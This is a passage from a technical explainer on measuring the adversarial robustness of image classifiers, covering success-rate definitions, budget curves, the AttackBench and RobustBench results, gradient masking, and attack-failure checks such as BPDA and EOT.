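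They obtained 0.83 with a detector that checks whether the prediction is stable under six mild changes, including a small rotation, blur and JPEG compression. This fits the photograph experiment, since the fragility that made many iterative pictures fail once printed also helps a detector spot them. The checks need several extra runs of the classifier per picture, and on clean data they were worse than the classifier's confidence at finding ordinary mistakes.

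Other detectors examine the network's internal activity. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared three of these with their own method, which hides one pixel at a time and measures how unevenly the pixels affect the output and the middle layers. They used PGD on CIFAR-10 and varied the confidence by changing the budget. The scores are again AUROC.

| Detector | Low confidence | Mixed confidence | High confidence |
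|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty | 0.606 | 0.753 | 0.834 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.578 | 0.812 | 0.935 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.578 | 0.813 | 0.962 |
| ML-LOO | 0.767 | 0.953 | 0.996 |

In an earlier test that did not deliberately vary the confidence, the second and third detectors scored 0.970 and 0.958 against PGD. With mixed confidence, each scored about 15 points lower, while ML-LOO fell only from 0.999 to 0.953. All four did best on the high-confidence pictures, so the attacks with higher loss were easier to detect. But the low-confidence pictures also had a much smaller budget, so the experiment does not separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the size of the change.

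A detector's score against one attack at one confidence level is therefore a poor guide to its general accuracy. A useful evaluation covers a range of confidence levels at a fixed budget and includes an attacker who knows about the detector. When Kalita and Singh ran such a test on their stability check, the adapted attack could evade the check but fooled the classifier much less often.

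## Measuring success as the budget grows

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and an attack with a fixed budget makes it mislabel 450 of those 900. The attack success rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%. The robust accuracy is the share of all 1,000 pictures that the classifier still labels correctly, or 45%. With C for the accuracy on unaltered pictures, S for the success rate and R for robust accuracy:

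R = C(1 − S)

Both rates depend on which pictures are in the test. For a rate r measured on n pictures, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) either side of r. That is 3.1 percentage points for the robust accuracy and 3.3 for the success rate, which is measured on only 900 pictures. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the interval narrows to about one point either side.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same pictures. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, model A withstands the attack on 60 where model B fails, and B withstands it on 40 where A fails. A leads by 20 pictures, or two percentage points, and the 95% margin of error on that lead is 1.96 × √(60 + 40), or about 20 pictures, which is also about two points. Treating the two results as independent would more than double the margin.

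The interval doesn't account for the weakness of the attack, which makes robust accuracy look higher than it is. To estimate this error, Xie and colleagues added 16 other attacks to their own and tested the combination on ten leading CIFAR-10 models. It lowered AutoAttack's figure by 0.07 to 0.18 points on nine of the models and by 0.99 on the tenth, which mixes the outputs of two networks. On most of these models, the choice of pictures therefore affects the figure more than the remaining weakness of the attack. The type of picture matters too. Xie and colleagues found a significant gap between the results of attacking ImageNet models on a million pictures from the web and the results on the ImageNet test set.

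### Different denominators

The same test can yield three different "success rates":

| Pictures counted as successes | Divided by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 450 that the attack changed from right to wrong | The 900 labelled correctly before the attack | 50% |
| The same 450 | All 1,000 | 45% |
| All 550 with a wrong label after the attack | All 1,000 | 55% |

Dong, Fu and colleagues compared 16 models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020). For untargeted attacks, they calculate the success rate only over images the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives the 50% figure. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues also count images the model had already misclassified, which gives 55%. The AttackBench success rate and robust accuracy therefore add up to 100%, but the success rate is already 10% before any attack. Carlini and colleagues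 note that papers also disagree on whether an adversarial example has to start from a correctly classified image.

For targeted attacks, the 2020 benchmark defines the success rate as the share of all pictures that end up with the chosen wrong label. A picture given a different wrong label counts as a failed attack, so subtracting this rate from 100% can overstate robust accuracy.

Even a consistent success rate can mislead when models differ in clean accuracy. RobustBench lists a small, verifiably robust network that labels 44.73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 32.64% under attack, and a WideResNet with 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy. The attack success rate is about 27% on both. By that measure alone the two seem equally robust, although the WideResNet labels more than twice as many attacked pictures correctly.

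In the 2017 momentum study, Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by using only images that all seven of their models labelled correctly. This allows a fair comparison between the models, but such images are probably easier than average, and readers can't convert the results into robust accuracy on the whole test set. The simplest remedy is to publish three counts: images tested, images labelled correctly before the attack, and images still labelled correctly after it.

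### Building the curve

A success-versus-budget curve repeats the test at many budgets. It is the same curve as robust accuracy against budget turned upside down, provided the success rate counts every wrong label over all pictures. A tester can build it as follows:

1. Choose budgets from zero to a very large value, for example 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32, 64 and 128 grey levels.
2. At budget zero, classify the unaltered pictures and record the errors.
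3. At the next budget, attack every picture that has survived so far, with steps in proportion to the budget.
4. For each picture, record the lowest budget at which any attack succeeded, and count the picture as lost at that budget and every larger one.
5. Continue to the largest budget and plot the share of pictures that survive at each.

Step 4 is valid because the box for a larger budget contains the box for every smaller one. If FGSM fools the classifier at a budget of four but overshoots and fails at eight, the image found at four still counts as a successful attack at eight.

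The tester can reuse earlier work because any image allowed at a smaller budget is also allowed at a larger one. If PGD fails at a budget of four, the attack at six can start from the highest-loss image it found. Some attacks should still start afresh, because that image may sit at a low local maximum of the loss that an attack with the larger budget could have avoided.

A curve built this way can never show accuracy rising with the budget, so it can hide a broken attack. Running the attack on all the pictures at every budget at least once, and keeping the uncorrected results, makes such a failure easier to spot.

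Scaling the step size with the budget lets the attack cross the box at large budgets without jumping between its edges at small ones. According to the appendix by Dong, Fu and colleagues, the basic iterative method took 20 steps of 0.15ε at each budget for the 2020 curves, or 3ε in all.

For undefended models, the budgets near zero need to be closer together than the whole numbers above. In the 2020 benchmark, an ordinary ResNet-56 already misclassified half of the CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of 0.002, or about half a grey level. A curve that starts at one grey level would miss most of the decline in accuracy. Ordinary image files cannot store changes that small, so this part of the curve describes attacks that change the network's input values directly.

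### Searching for each picture's smallest budget

The alternative is to search separately for the smallest budget that works on each image. Cinà and colleagues do this with fixed-budget attacks such as PGD. For L-infinity attacks, the search starts with a budget of one grey level and doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success. Once the search has found one budget that fails and one that works, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between them.

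Suppose a picture's smallest successful budget is 5.3 grey levels. The attack fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. It then succeeds at 6, fails at 5, succeeds at 5.5, fails at 5.25, and succeeds at 5.375 and 5.3125. After these ten runs, the tester knows this budget lies between 5.25 and 5.3125.

The benchmark allows ten runs per picture, with 2,000 calls to the model in total. A gradient step normally uses two calls, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, so each run gets about 100 steps. Sorting the pictures by the smallest perturbation budget found for each then gives the whole curve of success rate against budget, with no further attacks.

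A sweep over ten non-zero budgets takes at most the same ten runs per picture, and fewer if the tester drops pictures as they fail. But it only places each picture between two neighbouring budgets, for example between four and six. The search gives much finer results. It also provides a standard figure at 8/255, because it doubles the budget from one grey level and so tries exactly eight before counting a picture as surviving there.

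Unlike the sweep, the search depends on the assumption that an attack that works at one budget works at every larger one. Suppose FGSM fools the classifier on a picture only at budgets between 5 and 7. The doubling search tries 4, 8, 16 and so on, so it misses these errors, while a sweep that includes 6 would find one. Also, if an iterative attack fails by bad luck, the search uses its remaining runs on budgets that are too large.

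Minimum-change attacks need only one run per picture, but PGD needs a separate run at each budget. PGD uses whatever budget it has, so after a single run at 8/255, nearly all its pictures differ from the originals by the full eight levels. Sorting those pictures by the size of their changes would produce a curve with hardly any errors at smaller budgets.

Another drawback of the search for a two-stage attack is that its final pictures barely cross the decision boundary, so they have a low true-label loss. A tester who wants confident errors is better off keeping the sweep and plotting the median true-label loss at each budget next to the success rate. The highest loss in a box cannot fall as the box grows, so if the attack finds a lower loss at a larger budget, the tester can also reuse the picture from the smaller budget.

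### Reading the curve

The robust accuracy curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. Readers can compare models or attacks vertically, by the accuracy at the same budget, or horizontally, by the budget needed to lower accuracy to the same level, such as 50%.

A larger budget never lowers the success rate of a perfect search, but it can make a one-step attack overshoot and do worse. In the one-pixel example from the section on training, FGSM succeeds at a budget of 0.75 and fails at 1.

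Dong and colleagues saw this on a real network, Inception v3, in their 2017 momentum study. They attacked it with FGSM, the basic iterative method and their momentum attack at budgets from 1 to 40 grey levels. As the budget grew, both iterative attacks soon reached 100% success and stayed there, but FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets. They attribute the fall to the straight-line assumption no longer holding.

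The iterative attacks used steps of one grey level, and the number of steps grew with the budget. At a budget of one, all three attacks therefore took the same single step. At a budget of 40, Dong's group compared iterative attacks that used 40 gradients with FGSM, which used one. The sweep shows that adversarial versions of every image existed even as FGSM failed to find them for more and more images, but it does not show which attack makes better use of a given amount of computation.

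The same images were also tested on a ResNet-152 whose gradients the attacks had not used. Success rates on this model grew roughly linearly with the budget for all three attacks, and fastest with momentum. An attacker who needs a particular success rate on the ResNet-152 can therefore reach it with a smaller, less visible change by using momentum.

The gap between the FGSM curve and an iterative curve measures how many more errors the extra gradient steps cause. The 2020 benchmark gives this gap at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for ADP, a set of three networks trained to make different mistakes, and for PGD-AT, Mądry's PGD-trained network.

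| Model | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under the basic iterative method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 56.0% | 12.2% | 43.8 points |
| ResNet-56, undefended | 21.6% | 0.0% | 21.6 points |
| PGD-AT | 56.0% | 48.3% | 7.7 points |
| TRADES | 60.9% | 56.8% | 4.1 points |

ADP and PGD-AT look identical under FGSM but are 36 points apart under the iterative attack. This iterative attack started from the original image, though the earlier tests of starting points suggest that starting from the FGSM result would change little on robust models.

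Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of steps at a fixed budget. They consider a model whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after ten. The number of steps is a reasonable measure of how much computation an attack needs, but it is a weak argument for the defence because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. The accuracy at which the curve flattens matters more than the number of steps it takes to get there.

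### Why the ranking can reverse

Two models' curves can cross, so that the model that is more robust at one budget is less robust at another. The 2020 benchmark contains enough figures to locate such crossings. The table shows results for the basic iterative method, and its 50% column gives the median size of the smallest successful changes, converted to grey levels.

| Model | Accuracy with no attack | Budget at which accuracy reaches 50% | Accuracy at 8/255 |
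|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 9.4 levels | 56.8% |
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 7.7 levels | 48.3% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 4.1 levels | 34.3% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 4.6 levels | 23.5% |

RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. Convex is a network whose training aims for a mathematical guarantee at a budget of 2/255. RSE starts 20 points ahead of Convex and is still slightly ahead when its accuracy has fallen to 50%, at a budget of about 4.6/255. At 8/255 it is 11 points behind, so the curves cross between these budgets. Testing only at 4/255 would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from testing only at 8/255.

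The reversal occurs because training for robustness often gives up some clean accuracy in exchange for a slower decline, so the model that starts with higher accuracy may also lose it faster. PGD-AT and TRADES show a milder version of this trade-off. PGD-AT leads by 2.4 points on unaltered images, but TRADES leads by 8.5 points at 8/255.

The budget at which the curves cross depends on the attack. RSE's random noise makes its gradients noisy, so a stronger attack might lower its curve further and move the crossing to a smaller budget. It could not remove the crossing, because no attack changes the results at budget zero.

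Models can also be nearly level at one budget and far apart at another, as Durgule's two clothing classifiers were at 0.1 and 0.2.

A claim that one model is more robust than another needs a stated range of budgets. If the two models' curves don't cross within the range relevant to the application, the claim holds throughout that range. If they do cross, the choice of model depends on how large a change the attacker can make unnoticed and how often attacks will occur. A system that mostly receives unmodified images may be better off with the model that has higher clean accuracy.

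### Where large budgets lose their meaning

The measure assumes that the correct label stays the same when the pixels change. This stops being true when the changes are large enough to make a picture unrecognisable, and misclassifying it is then no longer a meaningful mistake. Carlini and colleagues report that people can often still read MNIST digits after changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but that changes of 0.2, or 51 grey levels, make most CIFAR-10 pictures completely unrecognisable.

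At a budget of 0.5, no classifier can be robust, because every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey and the attacker can turn any picture into the same solid grey square. The classifier has to give that square a single label, which is wrong for every picture of any other class. In a test with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 10%.

A similar limit applies at smaller budgets. If two pictures from different classes differ by at most 0.3 at every pixel, the picture halfway between them is within 0.15 of both. Any label the classifier gives this midpoint is wrong for at least one of the two, so no training method can make a model robust on both at a budget of 0.15.

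The right-hand end of the curve is still useful for checking the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until success reaches 100%, because an attack that cannot fool a model even with unlimited changes is faulty. They also advise reporting the size of the change for unlimited attacks, since the success rate should always be 100% and so doesn't measure the model's robustness.

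For comparing models, it makes sense to stop at a much smaller budget, where people still agree on the labels. The tester can find that budget by showing people pictures altered at several budgets along the curve. It will differ between datasets, as the digits and CIFAR-10 pictures show.

### One number for the whole curve

A curve is awkward to put in a table, so researchers often summarise it. The median smallest change is the budget at which accuracy reaches 50%, and it ignores how the curve behaves on either side. Cinà and colleagues use the area under the robust accuracy curve:

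A = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

Here ρ(ε) is robust accuracy at budget ε, and ε₀ is the largest budget measured. If ε₀ is large enough for the attack to succeed on every image, the area under the curve equals the smallest budget that fools the model, averaged over all images, with images the model already gets wrong counted as zero.

If four pictures fail at budgets of 0, 2, 6 and 12 grey levels, robust accuracy is 75% for budgets up to 2, 50% from 2 to 6, and 25% from 6 to 12. The area under the accuracy curve is 0.75 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 5, which is also the average of the four budgets.

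Very different models can have the same area. If a second model fails on all four pictures at a budget of 5, its average is 5, the same as the original model's. At a budget of 4, the second model gets all four pictures right while the original gets two, but at 8 the second gets none right and the original still gets one. A few pictures that resist very large changes can also raise the area a great deal. The area should therefore be measured only up to a budget where the labels still make sense, with the same limit for every model compared.

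#### How AttackBench ranks attacks

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to rank attacks, with the models held fixed. For each picture, they take the smallest successful change that any tested attack found. These changes form the curve of an imaginary best attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which that curve reaches zero. An attack's score on one model, called local optimality, is:

(C · ε₀ − A_attack) / (C · ε₀ − A_best)

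C is the model's clean accuracy, so C · ε₀ is the area if no attack succeeds. An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the best result on every image scores 1.

In the four-picture example, C · ε₀ is 0.75 × 12 = 9 and the best area is 5. Suppose another attack needs 0, 4, 6 and 16 grey levels. The measurement stops at 12, so the last picture counts as 12 and the area is 5.5. The attack's score is (9 − 5.5)/(9 − 5), or 87.5%.

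AttackBench averages these scores over several models to get a global score. The table shows some results for L-infinity attacks on five CIFAR-10 models. PDPGD is an attack that looks for the smallest change, and ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The middle column shows the share of pictures for which the attack found an error at any budget.

| Attack | Errors found at any budget | Global score |
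|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 100% | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD | 100% | 97.5% |
| Basic iterative method (Foolbox) | 99.9% | 94.6% |
| PDPGD | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Auto-PGD (ART) | 94.5% | 77.5% |
| FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% |

Auto-PGD is designed for a fixed budget, but when combined with a doubling search over budgets, it found smaller changes than the attacks designed to minimise the change. This weakens the case for choosing a minimum-change attack just to get the whole curve of success against budget. FGSM also had a search over budgets and still ranked near the bottom, although it took about eight seconds, compared with more than 600 for targeted Auto-PGD.

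An attack's implementation affects its measured success almost as much as the algorithm does. ART's version of Auto-PGD scored 20 points below the original. Cinà and colleagues found that it makes five random starts by default, while the original makes one, so it runs out of model calls before the search reaches small budgets. When total computation is fixed, extra restarts can weaken a search over many budgets, even though they would strengthen a test at a single budget.

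On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy loss and AdvLib uses DLR. The loss seems unlikely to account for the 58-point gap, because the original code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 with the same loss. AdvLib is the only library they tested that accepts a separate budget for each image in a batch, which a per-image search needs. The way the code handled the search may therefore explain more of the gap.

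The score has two limitations. It compares each attack with the best of those tested, so an error that they all miss doesn't lower any attack's score. It also counts every budget up to ε₀, including ones far above 8/255 on a robust model, so a tester who cares only about 8/255 could reasonably prefer an attack that does better there but has a slightly lower score. No attack scored 100%, which is a good reason to combine several and keep the smallest successful change for each picture.

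### The RobustBench standings

RobustBench measures CIFAR-10 models at a single L-infinity budget of 8/255. It runs AutoAttack on every entry and also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular model. It ranks models by the lowest resulting accuracy, which it calls the "best known robust accuracy". The table shows selected ranks as of 2 April 2026, when the newest entries in the ranking dated from 2024.

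| Place | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 7 | The fourth-placed model with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| 79 | Mądry's PGD-trained network | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |

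The leading network used 300 million synthetic pictures in training. It is almost 30 points more robust than Mądry's network. Its clean accuracy is about one point below that of the ranking's undefended model, which has 94.78% clean accuracy and no robustness. But an attacker limited to changes of eight grey levels can still make the leading network mislabel about one in five of the pictures it otherwise gets right.

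MeanSparse is a component that developers add to a finished robust model to suppress small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, it seems to raise robust accuracy by 1.57 points on the leading model and by 1.01 on the fourth. But an Auto-PGD attack with an approximate gradient for the added component lowered the accuracy of both below that of the models they were built on. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench gives the top model a best known accuracy of 42.66%. MeanSparse raised that model's AutoAttack score to 44.78%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 42.25%. In all three cases, the apparent gain appeared because AutoAttack was weaker than the adapted attack, so RobustBench's best-known column is the one to quote.

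That column can lag behind published attacks. For example, the ranking still listed 68.06% for the two-network mixture after Xie and colleagues had reached 67.07% on it. A few older entries also use a budget of 0.031, about 7.9 grey levels, which slightly favours them over models tested at eight.

The RobustBench standings do not include curves, so they do not show whether the leading model at 8/255 also leads at 4/255 or 12/255. Many of the models can be downloaded from RobustBench, so a tester choosing between two can test both at a range of budgets.

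## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

If an attack fools a classifier on only 5% of the pictures the classifier originally got right, either few of the boxes around those pictures contain an error or the attack missed errors. Attacks commonly miss errors. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to gradients that misled the attack. They then adapted their attacks to those seven and broke six completely and one partly.

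### The checks in order

The table starts with checks that need only about ten images. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) recommends running them before a full attack, because faulty gradients would waste the attack's computation.

| Check | Sign that the attack failed | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the gradient on ten pictures | The gradient is zero, or the code returns an error | A loss too close to zero, or a part with no derivative | Use a margin loss or divide the logits; approximate the part when computing gradients |
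| Make tiny random changes to the ten pictures | The loss changes by 10% or more on average | Randomness in the model, or a jagged loss | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Run FGSM and PGD separately | FGSM fools the model on pictures where PGD fails | PGD is stuck at a low peak | Change the step length and add restarts |
| Plot the loss at every step | The loss is still rising at the last step | Too few steps, or steps that are too short | Double the number of steps until success levels off |
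| Remove the budget | Success stays below 100% | A flat loss, or a coding error | Change the loss and check the code |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes per picture | Noise finds errors that the gradients missed | Misleading gradients | Average the gradients, or add an attack that uses none |
| Try pictures made on a similar model | They fool the model where the white-box attack fails | Gradient masking | Keep these successes and repair the white-box attack |

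One of these signs is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one. A two-stage attack hides this sign because it keeps the best image it finds, so it never does worse than FGSM. To check for the sign, the tester also has to run PGD from the original image and compare the result with FGSM.

Average success rates can also hide an attack's failures. Suppose PGD fools a model on 500 images and a transfer attack fools it on 300. PGD appears stronger, but if it failed on 40 of those 300 images, it missed at least 40 of the model's errors. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks image by image. A few such misses are normal, but many are strong evidence of gradient masking.

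Pintor and colleagues treat an attack as unfinished if the last ten steps on its loss plot account for 1% or more of the total improvement. They found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. On one defence, this discarded a successful image in 33% of cases.

The check without a budget is the hardest to interpret. No model can withstand unlimited changes, so any failure is due to the attack. Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six published robust models, using ten pictures each, and Auto-PGD failed on at least two pictures for every model. Their conclusion that the accuracies measured at 8/255 are unreliable goes further than the evidence, because an unlimited attack moves far from the original picture and can get stuck in regions that an attack at 8/255 never enters. AutoAttack's figures at 8/255 also held up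 on nearly all the leading models that Xie's group tested with extra attacks. A failure without a budget is a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the result at 8/255 is wrong.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

Take a classifier with two classes that is almost certain of the correct label. Let Δ be the correct logit minus the wrong one, z_y − z_w. The probability of the correct class is p_y = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is:

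∇L = (1 − p_y) ∇(z_w − z_y)

The gradient of the margin, ∇(z_w − z_y), sets the direction of the attack. The factor 1 − p_y only scales this gradient, and is roughly e^(−Δ) when Δ is large. It is 0.12 at Δ = 2, 0.000045 at Δ = 10 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at Δ = 20.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient does no harm if the computer stores it accurately. But every number format has a smallest positive value, and the computer rounds anything far below it to zero. Yu and Xu's *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* gives the gap Δ at which e^(−Δ) rounds to zero as 16.64 in half precision (16 bits), 103.28 in single precision (32 bits) and 744.44 in double precision (64 bits). Code that subtracts p_y from 1 can get zero at a smaller gap, because single precision already rounds p_y to exactly 1 at Δ = 20.

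Suppose Δ is 20 and brightening one pixel raises the margin at a rate of 0.5. The table shows the derivative of three losses with respect to that pixel.

| Loss | Factor applied to the margin gradient | Derivative for the pixel | Value in half precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 20 | 0.013 | 0.0067 | about 0.0067 |
| Margin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

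With plain cross-entropy the pixel doesn't move, although the attacker should brighten it. Dividing the logits by 20 reduces the gap between them from 20 to 1 and leaves the label unchanged. The factor that scales the cross-entropy gradient becomes 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The gradient is also divided by 20, because the division shrinks the slope of the logits. The margin loss has no such factor, so its gradient doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Lowering the cross-entropy against the wrong class also works, because that loss is large when the model is confident in the correct class.

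With two classes, these remedies all give the same gradient signs. With more classes, dividing the logits also changes the relative weights of the wrong classes. If two wrong logits are 0 and −2, cross-entropy weights them 7.4 to 1, but after division by 20 it weights them 1.1 to 1. The attack may then move in a different direction.

Yu and Xu blame ordinary rounding errors as well as vanished gradients for overestimates of robustness. They rescaled the logits at every step to hold Δ at a chosen value and found that rounding errors were smallest, and PGD strongest, when Δ was about 1. But the pattern was similar in half, single and double precision, except for the gap at which the attack failed completely. If rounding were the main cause, double precision should have removed most of the effect. Rescaling also changes the weights on the wrong classes, which seems a better explanation.

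Vanished gradients are easier to confirm. Yu and Xu found logit gaps in the thousands in one defence, Neural Level Sets, which are too large even for double precision. On TRADES the gaps stayed below about 10, so the gradient did not vanish. The remedy can matter a great deal against defensive distillation, a training method that produces extreme logits. In tests on 100 pictures by Pintor and colleagues, the distilled network kept 95% accuracy when the attack used its probabilities and 1% when it used the logits. Under Auto-PGD, accuracy was 99% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss.

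### Three failures in ordinary networks

Attacks can also fail on networks that nobody designed to resist them. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identified three causes of failure: a loss near zero, parts of the network that are not smooth, and models that need more attack steps.

When the loss was near zero, Lee and Chandrakasan measured it against the second most likely class instead. The parts of the network that are not smooth are the ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and the max-pooling units, which pass on only their largest input. A change to the picture can switch a unit on or off, so the gradient computed beforehand no longer applies. In one small network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units. Lee and Chandrakasan replaced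 both types of unit with smooth approximations when computing gradients, but still tested the attacked pictures on the real network.

The table gives accuracy at a budget of 4/255 for networks trained without any defence.

| Network and attack | Original attack | Near-zero loss corrected | Smooth gradients | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network, FGSM | 28.66% | 9.93% | 26.92% | 6.89% |
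| Small CIFAR-10 network, PGD | 6.26% | 0.10% | 6.11% | 0.07% |
| SVHN WideResNet, FGSM | 49.74% | 45.46% | 39.69% | 34.30% |
| SVHN WideResNet, PGD | 4.06% | 3.73% | 3.79% | 3.69% |

The corrections helped FGSM far more than PGD, which already recomputes its gradient as units switch. Part of FGSM's gain may come from extra attempts, because Lee and Chandrakasan applied each correction to the pictures where the original attack had failed. They gave PGD extra random starts to even out the comparison, but plain FGSM has no random start to repeat.

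Five steps of PGD, with a limit on the total size of the change, were too few to test a WideResNet trained with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights. It kept 7.11% accuracy under this attack, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, the network trained with the penalty kept less than 0.1%, so the penalty had only slowed the attack down.

Lee and Chandrakasan recovered some of the lost speed by choosing a better starting point. They used two of the five gradients to find a direction in which the loss curves sharply, then started PGD from a point in that direction. Accuracy fell to 4.82% with one version of this method and 3.60% with another. The starting point made little difference in the longer attacks on robust models, but it can matter when the attacker can compute only a few gradients.

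These errors can change a study's conclusion. A network 16 times as wide as another seemed 10.14 percentage points more robust under one PGD attack, but only 0.41 points after the corrections. An adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD fell only from 65.58% to 64.82%, as one would expect of a model whose robustness doesn't depend on faulty gradients.

### Defences with non-differentiable or random parts

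Some defences process the picture before classifying it, for example by JPEG compression, which rounds values and so has no useful derivative. If g is the processing and f the classifier, the attacker needs the gradient of f(g(x)). Athalye and colleagues introduced a way to approximate it, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

1. Run the picture through the real g and f to get the loss.
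2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x), the processed picture.
3. Use that gradient to change x, as if g had left the picture unchanged.

This works because g(x) usually looks much like x, so a change that raises the loss on one tends to raise it on the other. The approximation is meant only for the gradient calculation. When Athalye and colleagues also removed the real processing from step 1, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

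Pintor and colleagues tested a JPEG defence combined with a layer that distorts the classifier's outputs. The original evaluation attacked the undefended network with a method that stops just past the decision boundary, then passed the resulting images through the defence. Accuracy was 74%. It fell to 1% under an attack that combined BPDA with PGD steps that increased the classifier's confidence in the wrong class.

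Random defences need a different remedy. If the model adds new noise each time it runs, a gradient from one run may point in a direction that is useless on the next. The attacker can average the gradient over n random draws r_1 to r_n:

∇L ≈ (1/n) Σ_i ∇L(θ, x, y; r_i)

This method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), multiplies the computation in each step by n. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the noise to a single value. If the attack still fails, the noise was not what stopped it, and the attack itself probably has a fault.

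Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, applied EOT to parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals. At a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD without the noise and 60.60% with it. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, the noisy network kept 44.50%, more than six points below the network without noise, so the noise had made the network less robust.

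This defence had passed the five checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2018. Four of them are in the table: FGSM against PGD, transfer, the unlimited budget and random noise. The fifth is whether a larger budget raises success. Noise can weaken the gradients enough to inflate accuracy by ten points without making FGSM better than PGD, so passing all five checks is weak evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case.

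A randomised model also makes successful attacks harder to count. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that one defence mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time by chance, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the model made a mistake. The tester should classify each attacked picture many times and report how often it fools the model.

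### Planting an error for the attack to find

The checks so far look for signs of failure. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a direct test, in which the tester changes the model so that every box certainly contains an error. For each picture, the test works as follows:

1. Keep all the model's layers except the last.
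2. Draw random pictures from well inside the box and others from its boundary.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner pictures, including the original, in one class and the boundary pictures in another.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class model and record whether it finds a picture in the second class.

If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every boundary picture is a planted error. The test also needs a random search with about as many tries as the attack had. If the random search does as well as the attack, the planted errors were too easy to find.

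Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks on 11 of them found the planted errors less than 95% of the time. On one defence, a teacher-guided training method, the attack found them for only 4% of pictures. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found a planted error every time. On the real defence, the improved attack reduced accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

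The test misses some faults. One flawed evaluation passed although it measured the loss against the predicted label instead of the correct one. The two-class model always labels the original picture correctly, so the two labels are the same and the mistake has no effect. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they broke the real defences, so a low score means that a better attack may exist, but the errors an attack has already found still count.

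### Why no fixed recipe is enough

By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence knew to test it with an attack adapted to it. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Nearly all had undergone such a test, but all 13 proved substantially weaker than claimed. The team used only known techniques, but no single attack would have broken every defence. The table shows three of the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of about 8/255.

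| Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | What the new attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the picture |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Below 5% | Removed unstable logarithms, used a margin loss and targeted each wrong class |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | Below 0.5% | Moved the network's internal features towards those of a wrong class |

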